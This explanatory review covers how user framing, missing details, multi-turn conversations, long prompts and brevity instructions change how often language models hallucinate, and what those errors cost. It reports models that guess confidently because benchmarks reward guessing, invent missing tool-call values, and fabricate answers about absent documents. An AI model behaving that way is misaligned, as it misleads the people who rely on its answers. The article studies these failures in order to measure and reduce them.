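# How user framing, task specification and expectations affect how often language models hallucinate and what the errors cost

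## What hallucination is and how a request leads to a costly error

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write code and draft professional work. The text usually reads well whether or not it is true. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but either false or unsupported by the model's sources. How often hallucinations occur depends partly on the model and partly on the request, including what the user leaves out, how long an answer they want and what they take for granted. The harm a hallucination causes depends largely on the person who reads it.

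### The basic terms

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from November 2025 in which three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are hallucinations. One organization that does use the initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A hallucination can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the regulator approved it.

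Fabrication is hallucination in which a model invents something, such as a court case or a reference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave one about learning and playing games and dated it 2007 at MIT. Kalai wrote a different dissertation, at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking "Which PGGB do you mean?" When a model can abstain, we need two measures to describe it instead of a single error rate. Coverage is the share of requests it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those 40 wrong has 40% coverage and 25% selective risk.

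Researchers use the word "hallucination" less consistently than these definitions suggest. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve it for errors stated with confidence, since a hedged error such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" warns the reader. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

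The same looseness explains a dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio reviews a proof that any computable model must hallucinate on some inputs, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain. Much of the disagreement arises because the proof allows exactly one correct output for each input, so an "I don't know" counts as a failure.

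### Why a model guesses

Guessing starts in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next word of existing text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with an easier task, sorting candidate answers into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. They prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities fit its training data.)

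When facts follow no pattern, a model can't work out which statements about them are true. A person's name, for example, gives no clue to which of 365 possible birthdays is right. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Capital cities appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

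Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage it. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is 1%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its marking scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

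Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on a ranking. Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. It answered 97% of the questions (its coverage), and 79% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). The figures for GPT-5-mini are 37% and 57%.

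Accuracy scores also penalize safeguards against hallucination. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the model would look worse to a developer tracking accuracy. This is evidence that accuracy scoring gives developers an incentive to avoid such safeguards, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination the scoring has caused.

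### A score that makes abstention pay

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the score and to state it in the question. The instruction asks the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

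This is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering improves the expected score only when p exceeds the stated confidence t. When t is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, as in an ordinary exam.

| Threshold t | Loss for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
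| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the middle penalty as 2. The formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first two rows and abstain in the third.

Current models only partly follow such an instruction. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues added one to the SimpleQA questions for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, lower than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

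The opposite instruction was a short addition to the prompt telling GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess. With it, the model left 1.5% of the same questions unanswered instead of 63.2%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its wrong answers more than tripled, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was as likely to abstain as to answer at 38.6% confidence when the prompt stated no confidence threshold for answering. It therefore often answered even when its confidence was well below 50%. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, and a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

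Training on the new score might close the gap, but the one direct trial here showed no consistent gain, though it used only 504 training questions per run. In that trial, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with an equivalent score. They got better results by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate checker to withhold doubtful answers. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the checker had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler confidence filter. On a second question set, the checker scored worse than never answering.

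### From an error to a loss

Users rarely write a confidence threshold into a request, as Kalai and colleagues concede, and the right penalty depends on what the answer is for. An invented acronym does less damage than an invented load limit for an elevator. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, also name the use, the level of trust and the user's expertise among the things that determine harm. A simple product brings these together:

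**expected loss = chance of an error given the request × chance the reader acts on it × loss if they do**

A hypothetical example shows why all three factors matter. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $1,000. Tool A errs on 5% of requests, and its users act on 90% of those errors, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $45 per request. Tool B errs on 10% of requests, but its users act on only 30% of those errors, so its expected loss is lower, at $30 per request. Tool A would have to reduce its error rate to about 3.3% to match Tool B's expected loss.

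The request affects the first factor, and the kind of request can predict fabrication better than the choice of model does. The second factor concerns only wrong answers, so it differs from general trust, which readers also base on things other than accuracy. Someone who accepts 90% of a tool's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones is well protected, but a survey of how much that person trusts the tool would not show this. The third factor is an average, so a few very large losses can dominate it.

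The factors are also not independent. If a tool is nearly always right, its users may stop checking its answers, and then a lower error rate raises the chance that an error goes unnoticed. The wording of a request can change both the content of an answer and how certain it sounds.

The product also leaves things out, mainly the value of right answers and the time spent checking. A tool that declines to answer every question has an expected loss of zero but is useless. Any claim that a change in wording or design reduces errors therefore needs to be accompanied by coverage, the share of questions the tool answers.

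### How researchers measure the effect of framing

Framing is wording that changes how a request is presented without changing what it asks. Researchers isolate the effect of framing, or of a missing detail, with paired prompts, which are two versions of a request that differ in one respect. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) builds such pairs from passages with questions. It removes every sentence that supports the answer from one version of the passage and keeps the original as the control. If a model errs more often on the cut version, the missing information is probably the cause.

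Another method is to ask about something the researcher has invented, so that any substantive answer must be wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models answered "NA" in 66% of 11,399 queries and classified the imaginary microbe in 33.6%. Even with the same request, the rate of classification varied widely by model, from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

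A program that marks answers by looking for an exact match will reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, as Terven and colleagues point out. Human markers are slow and expensive. Many studies now use another language model as the judge, but Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct. This is a problem for research on framing, because changing the framing often changes the length of the answer.

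Even when answers are graded without error, a score from a single prompt can mislead. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 older open-weight models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the prompt in ways that should make no difference. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the options. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% whatever the order, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed its answer on 31%. The researchers use the term "prompt multiplicity" for this pattern, in which individual answers change with the prompt while overall accuracy stays stable.

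An earlier abstract of the work, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, reports that more than 50% of responses on some benchmarks switched between correct and incorrect. The full paper uses a looser measure, which counts any change of answer, even from one wrong option to another, and even if only one variant differs. Reordering options also differs from rewording a question, and few people put multiple-choice questions to a chatbot. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how current chatbots respond to everyday rephrasing. It is still a valid warning about method, because a test that uses only one wording for each framing cannot separate the effect of the framing from the effect of its wording.

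On TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, the models changed their answers on only around a fifth of the questions, and most of their mistakes persisted under every prompt. To tell these errors from ones that a better prompt can fix, Kim and colleagues rephrase a question without adding information and check whether any version gets the right answer. If one does, the model had access to the fact and a better request could have obtained it. Otherwise, the model probably needs outside information. About ten paraphrases are enough to classify most errors stably.

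*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Its hallucination module has three parts: questions drawn from factual and satirical sources, false or controversial claims that the model should refute, and requests that the model must turn into a correct call to a software tool. The researchers varied how sure the user sounds and what the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) require, using several wordings for each condition. They called a model sensitive to a framing only if the difference passed a statistical test corrected for the number of comparisons.

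GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the written answers by majority vote, and people checked about 100 outputs in each part. Code checked most of the tool calls. The models tested date from May 2025 or earlier, so Phare's error rates no longer describe the best current systems, and its comparisons between framings are more useful.

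## Questions that leave out what the model needs

A user who asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming the chief has made an underspecified request, meaning one that omits information needed to answer it. A model can ask which chief the user means, or it can state an assumption and answer on that basis, for example "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache." It can also pick a chief without saying so and reply with the name of a tribe, in which case the user can't tell that the model guessed which chief they meant.

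### Asking and guessing

In *Wrong with Confidence*, the source of this example, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) deleted Geronimo's name from a quiz question about his tribe. They made 142 pairs of prompts this way, each containing a factual question with and without a key detail, and gave both versions to five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two versions of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). They kept the answer key the same, so the right answer to the cut question is still "Apache". They ran the tests in late May 2026, with a standing instruction to answer accurately and concisely.

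Across the five models, that makes 710 prompts of each kind:

| Outcome | Full question | Key detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
| Wrong answer | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
| Clarification request or refusal | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

With the detail removed, the models gave 28 fewer wrong answers, but right answers fell by almost half. Because most of the lost answers were right, selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, rose from 39% to 52%. The error rate across all requests changed little. The vague questions would even look slightly safer in an expected-loss calculation that ignores the value of right answers.

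The steady total also combines two opposite changes. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it went from right to wrong 97 times and from wrong to right 20 times, so guessing added a net 77 wrong answers. Judging by the counts, asking for clarification removed a little over 100, because the models tended to ask about questions they more often got wrong even when no detail was missing. Sadi and colleagues estimate that, for the same question and model, the missing detail multiplied the odds of an error (the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right) by about 4.

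All five models asked for clarification at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%, but they differed in how often they were wrong when they answered instead. Removing a detail from the question raised selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Selective risk was higher for specialist questions than for general ones (57.4% against 34.0%), although about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Removing a detail raised selective risk by about the same amount in both groups.

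The two human markers agreed on 92.5% of the factual answers they both scored, but both had counted many clarification requests as errors. An audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them replies to the cut questions. Without this correction, the number of wrong answers to the cut questions would have been nearly twice as high. Fourteen questions were also flawed in both versions because they referred to multiple-choice options that the models were not given. Excluding them lowers the two error rates to 34.1% and 48.8%, but the gap remains.

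### Which answers count as wrong

The 52% figure depends on keeping the original answer key. Suppose a model replies, "Sitting Bull was a Lakota chief." The sentence is true, but a marker counts it as wrong because the answer in the key is Apache. That is fair to a user who was thinking of Geronimo and now has the wrong tribe, but less fair as a measure of hallucination.

This problem probably affects only a small part of the result. Sadi and colleagues searched the text of the 471 answers to cut questions and found that only 27 (5.7%) named an assumed subject or mentioned the missing context before answering. Even if all 27 were marked wrong and we drop them, 218 of the remaining 444 answers (49%) are wrong, which is still ten points above the rate for full questions. The 49% is rough because a text search can miss unusual phrasings. Most of the other wrong answers presumably gave the user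 only the name of a tribe, or its equivalent, without showing whose tribe it was.

Scoring against the answer key can also give a model too much credit, because the model can sometimes be right by luck. Some questions still point strongly to one answer after details are removed, while others could refer to almost anything. The average therefore combines mild and severe omissions, and a different set of deletions would give a different figure.

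### How a guess reads

In the study, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge (wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "might"). Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". The other unhedged answers were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely".

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedges were too rare to be much help. If we tried to tell a random wrong answer from a random right one by how certain they sounded, we would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions with a missing detail and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

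Sadi and colleagues also asked models for the missing word in sentences such as "After the shift, the nurse said ___ was tired", where nothing indicates the nurse's gender. About three quarters of the completions used "they" or no pronoun. The others followed stereotypes closely. Nurses were "she" 117 times and "he" once, while engineers were "he" 73 times and "she" once. Teachers were "she" and "he" about equally often. The share of completions with a gendered pronoun ranged from 1.2% to 61.3% across models.

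Users also often leave out who they are. In one study, answers to 50 medical questions averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, 259 when the user claimed to be a patient, and 268 when the user claimed to be a physician or a researcher. The study measured only the length of these answers, so it is unclear whether the extra text helped. On a separate set of 50 safety questions, most answers included a warning even when the user claimed expertise. The rate was 94.4% for physicians, 89.6% for researchers, and 90.8% for anonymous users. It was 99.2% for patients, but their prompts also mentioned a new prescription, which may call for caution by itself.

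These results come from five open-weight models, tested in English with one setting for generating text. They do not show how often the leading commercial chatbots would ask for missing information.

### Vague questions in a large sample

A much larger study, *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), looked at questions that were already vague, without editing them. The researchers had GPT-4o (August 2024 version) answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 queries and scored every answer against a reference. They called a query "safe" if none of the six answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. GPT-4o also labelled each query for features such as negation, rare words and vagueness.

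The researchers then fitted an ordinal model, which suits outcomes that have an order but no exact distance between them. It estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds that a query falls into a riskier category, holding the other features constant. The last column below applies each multiplier to a query that would otherwise have a 20% chance of being risky.

| Feature | What it means | Odds ratio | 20% becomes |
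|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | No time, place, subject or scope, as in "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 | 37% |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | 31% |
| Answerability | A checkable answer exists, as in "Who wrote The Road?" | 0.33 | 8% |

The answerability result follows partly from the definition of answerability. GPT-4o had to label questions such as "Will Stock X crash next month?" as unanswerable, and a model can hardly get a question right when it has no checkable answer. Answerable and unanswerable queries also differed in so many other ways that Watson and colleagues give no adjusted estimate of the effect.

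Among queries with otherwise similar features, datasets and task formats, those that lacked specificity were about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky. The difference for clause complexity was 8 to 10 points. The adjustment matters because the odds ratios in the table don't account for dataset or format. Only 8% of queries were risky when the model had a passage to extract the answer from, compared with 44.5% when it had to answer in its own words without one. Questions from the SQuAD dataset were written to go with a passage, but the study used them both with and without it. Without the passage, such a question can be both vaguer and harder.

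The researchers stress that even the adjusted figure is a correlation. It also concerns a single model from 2024, GPT-4o, which both labelled the queries and answered them. The queries come from 13 question-answering datasets, including trivia and school science, and are rather different from what people type into a chatbot, although the paper calls them "real-world". The scoring also appears to have no category for a clarifying question. If GPT-4o replied "Which Tesla do you mean?", the study probably counted the reply as a hallucination, which is the mistake that the Geronimo audit corrected.

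The paired experiment is therefore better evidence that missing information causes errors, while the larger study suggests that the pattern extends beyond the 142 edited questions. The two effect sizes are not comparable.

### Missing values in tool calls

Many models can operate other software by making a tool call, a structured command with a slot for each value the software needs. In their Phare benchmark, Le Jeune and colleagues left one of the required values out of the user's request, so the right response was not to make the call. The models tended to invent the value and make the call anyway, and accuracy fell further than when the request contained extra information or needed a unit converted. None of these older models was a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering).

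A filled-in value can be far off, as in one of their examples, where the user gives the information in the wrong form instead of omitting it. The user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the search tool accepts only coordinates. The sample answer fills in coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town. A tool call can't express uncertainty about a value, so unless the product shows the coordinates to the user, the only visible sign of the error may be a list of restaurants in the wrong place.

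### Details that arrive later

In conversation, people often supply a missing detail a message or two later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recover once they have all the details. In one of their problems, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. If the melting comes up only in the last message, a model that answers earlier has to assume that nothing melts, which gives 3 hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

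The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces like this, covering code, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. As a control, the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

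Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and compared the runs near the top of each model's range with those near the bottom. The top scores fell by 16%, but the gap between top and bottom more than doubled. They attributed this to models proposing complete solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their earlier answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

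These scores measure task failure, which is broader than hallucination. A badly built database query lowers a model's score even if nothing in the query is made up.

Later work has reproduced the drop. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-message performance. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, some of them much newer, on 414 of the same tasks and scored only the final answer. Average accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% over several. For the newer models, the drop is now small on code but still large on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% on code and from 94% to 43% on database queries. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88% on code and from 95% to 51% on tool calls.

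More discussion did not help either. When the simulated user asked two questions about a requirement without changing it, average accuracy fell to 51.0%. When the user suggested a change and then rejected it, leaving the task as it was, accuracy fell to 47.4%. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the final answer contained the rejected detail. Models can therefore make errors because of details the user withdrew, as well as details the user never gave.

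For factual questions the loss is smaller and comes mostly from a different source, the rewording of the questions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that require linking several facts, rewrote each as a series of clues, and tested ten models. Answer scores fell by 17% without access to documents and by 11.7% when a search system supplied them. Without documents, the rewording accounted for 2.5 of the 4 points lost, and spreading the clues over several messages accounted for the other 1.5. With search, the rewording accounted for the whole average loss, partly because each new message gave the system another chance to find the right document and the model another chance to answer. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average with search, although its results varied more from run to run.

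*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75–100% of the multi-turn loss, though the smallest model tested became worse at single messages. Users may recover some of the loss by restating their request. When Laban and colleagues added a last message restating every detail, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It scored 90.9% when the same details arrived together as the first and only message. The difference suggests that earlier mistakes still affect the answer after the user has supplied every detail, and that a user who has worked out the full request may do better to put it in a new conversation.

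## Long prompts, short answers and long answers

The length of the prompt and the length of the requested answer can both affect how often a model makes errors. Researchers call the amount of text a model receives at once its context length, and they count it in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a user supplies a lot of text, such as a folder of contracts, there are more places where a fact could be and more near-matches that the model can mistake for it. The model also makes more claims in a long answer, and each one can be wrong.

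### Long documents and invented facts

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models questions about sets of documents. The prompts were 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, and the longest were roughly 150,000 English words.

The test uses RIKER, a method that *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) had introduced a few months earlier. RIKER generates documents from known facts, whereas most tests have people extract the facts from existing documents. For a set of leases, a program first fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, rents and dates, and records which clauses each lease contains and lacks. Templates then turn the entries into documents that vary in tone, order and standard wording. The same landlord can appear in several leases without contradiction because every document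 draws on one database.

A program can then compute the right answer to a question such as how much rent a landlord collects in a given month. No person or language model has to mark the answers, which avoids judges' bias towards long ones. Memorization is also less of a worry, since the program can generate fresh documents for each test.

Some of the questions are traps, asking about a person or company that appears in none of the documents or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of these trap questions for which a model makes up an answer. The median model's rate at 32K was about 25% of trap questions, not of all questions. If 5% of a company's questions concerned something missing from its documents, a 25% rate would produce about one fabrication in every 80 questions.

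The lowest rate at 32K was 1.19%, from GLM 4.5. At 200K, the lowest was 10.25%, from Qwen3 Next 80B. Both are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across four temperature settings (which control how randomly the model chooses words) and several kinds of hardware.

The rise from 1.19% to 10.25% is not a measure of what length does, because the two figures come from different models. Only 11 of the 35 models ran at 200K, and GLM 4.5 was not among them. Seven models had rates below 10% at 32K, and five of those seven never ran at 200K. A fairer comparison follows each model as its prompt grows:

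| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K | Change, 32K to 200K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% | +62.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% | +30.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% | +15.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% | +13.3 |
| Qwen3 235B (compressed) | 23.3% | 21.8% | 32.9% | +9.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% | +7.7 |
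| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.2% | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% | +4.9 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% | +0.7 |

All eleven models fabricated more at 200K than at 32K, by a median of 9.6 points, but the increases range from less than one point to more than 60. Fabrication rose much less between 32K and 128K. Of the 26 models that ran at both lengths, 19 fabricated more and seven fabricated less, with a median change of just under 4 points upward. Roig's statement that fabrication nearly triples at 128K refers to GLM 4.5, whose rate rose by two points from a very low base.

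The large increases are therefore concentrated above 128K and in a few models. GLM 4.7 fabricated less at 128K than at 32K and then more than four times as much at 200K, so a buyer would not have expected the increase from its results at shorter lengths. This supports Roig's advice that companies test a model at the length they will use.

The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of similar documents, because a longer prompt contains more leases and therefore more near-matches. Even with prompt length held at 32K, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of the time on one set of machines and 14.38% on another, a gap about twice the median effect of moving from 32K to 128K. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the gap.

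Long prompts also made some models repeat themselves until they hit the output limit. This happened most at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so can't easily break out of a loop. With 128K tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B failed this way on 14% of questions at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. People often choose temperature 0 for factual work, but higher temperatures gave less fabrication in slightly more than half (53%) of the combinations of model, length and hardware.

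### Finding a fact and declining to invent one

A model that finds facts reliably can still fail to notice when a fact is missing. At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of questions about a single document correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. On the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time.

Suppose a model always answers from the closest match in the documents. Asked for the rent on the Hartley lease, it gets the rent right if the documents include that lease. If they don't, it finds the Hadley lease and reports that rent instead. To decline, the model has to reject its closest match as not good enough, and its training must have made "the documents don't include that" an acceptable reply.

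Roig finds that fabrication rates depend more on a model's family than on its size, and infers that developers specifically trained the low-fabrication models not to invent answers. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time in its 8B version, 50% at 70B and 27% at 405B, while GLM 4.5 Air, which is far smaller than the largest Llama model, stayed under 4%. The evidence is indirect because Roig did not examine how these models were trained, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing.

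The two abilities can also decline at different rates. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.6 answered 57.9% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 69.5% of the trap questions. A benchmark limited to facts in the documents would have shown the drop in accuracy but not the tenfold rise in fabrication.

### Newer models and patient records

The models Roig tested date from around Christmas 2025, and none were proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) tested Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash and an open-weight Qwen model with prompts of up to 512,000 tokens, and found that fabrication stayed flat as the prompts grew.

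Refusals rose instead as prompts got longer. On questions with a false premise, Claude Haiku never refused at 2,000 tokens but refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000, the longest prompt in its test. Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% at 512,000. Gemini Flash refused less than 5% of the time at the four shortest lengths, then 35% and 25% at the two longest. A refusal is safer than an answer that accepts the false premise, but it doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the question. A marker who counts every failure to correct the premise as an error would mistake the rise in refusals for a rise in hallucination.

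These are small and mid-sized models, so the result may not describe the strongest ones. Results on medical records are also less reassuring. *ClinTraceBench* (September 2026) tested models on 1,500 questions about facts missing from a patient's record, so the right reply was always that the information is insufficient. Claude Haiku declined to answer 90.7% of the time with the full record and 99.4% with only the last visit. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 69.8% and 89.5%. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet also declined more often with only the last visit.

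Removing text helps only up to a point. With no record, Haiku answered all 1,500 questions, and Sonnet declined only 20.4%. Perhaps a little relevant text helps a model detect what information is missing, while a full record also contains many facts similar to the missing one, such as an earlier dose of the same drug.

A model that sees only the last visit also can't answer questions about earlier ones. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), an October test on clinical histories, measured this trade-off, averaging over four models. Accuracy on unanswerable questions was 14.8% with the full history and 33.5% with only the passages that a search found closest in meaning to the question. Compared with that search, a hybrid strategy raised accuracy on answerable questions from 50.2% to 63.1%, while accuracy on unanswerable ones fell slightly, to 30.9%. The low full-history figure may partly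 reflect poor performance overall, since at least one model given the full history scored below 17% on six of seven question types.

A search step lets the document collection grow while the prompt stays about the same size. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, built systems with this step around GPT-5.1 and enlarged the collection from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents. They measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. In their three more careful systems, it peaked around 50,000 documents, dipped at 100,000 and then recovered, with no steady decline. Faithfulness was highest with the automatic quality checks switched off, because a failed check could trigger a clean-up that deleted useful evidence. One clean-up removed 14 of 15 passages.

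### Longer questions

In a study of GPT-4o, Watson and colleagues compared short and long queries within each question format. When the model had to answer in its own words without a passage, the share of risky queries rose sharply with query length. When it had a passage to extract the answer from, the share stayed low regardless of length. Multiple-choice questions fell in between.

The result reverses when a regression pools the formats without controlling for them. Longer queries then look safer, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for each step on the researchers' length scale. This is probably because long queries are more common in the safer formats, so the pooled figure is weak evidence of what happens when one user writes a longer question.

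Even within the open-ended format, this is only a correlation. Long questions often require the model to link several facts, which is harder however the question is phrased. The results also don't justify leaving out details to shorten a question, because vagueness and similar features raised the risk most among short open-ended questions, where a missing name or date leaves the model with little other information.

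### Short answers to false stories

Developers often instruct chatbots to be brief, because short answers cost less and appear faster. Le Jeune and colleagues tested how this instruction affects answers to questions drawn largely from satirical articles. One question was which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In a sample wrong answer, the model names Italy, cites *Le Monde* and describes a secret agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

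The researchers gave each model about 430 prompts with one of four neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and about 446 with one of four instructions to answer briefly. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, with drops of up to 20%. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and all three Claude models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four others showed no significant difference.

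Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that correcting a falsehood requires a longer answer. A model can go along with the question by just naming a country, but a correction has to say that the story is untrue and perhaps explain why. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because "That story is satire" is only four words long. An instruction to answer in a few words may also imply that the question has a short, ordinary answer. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

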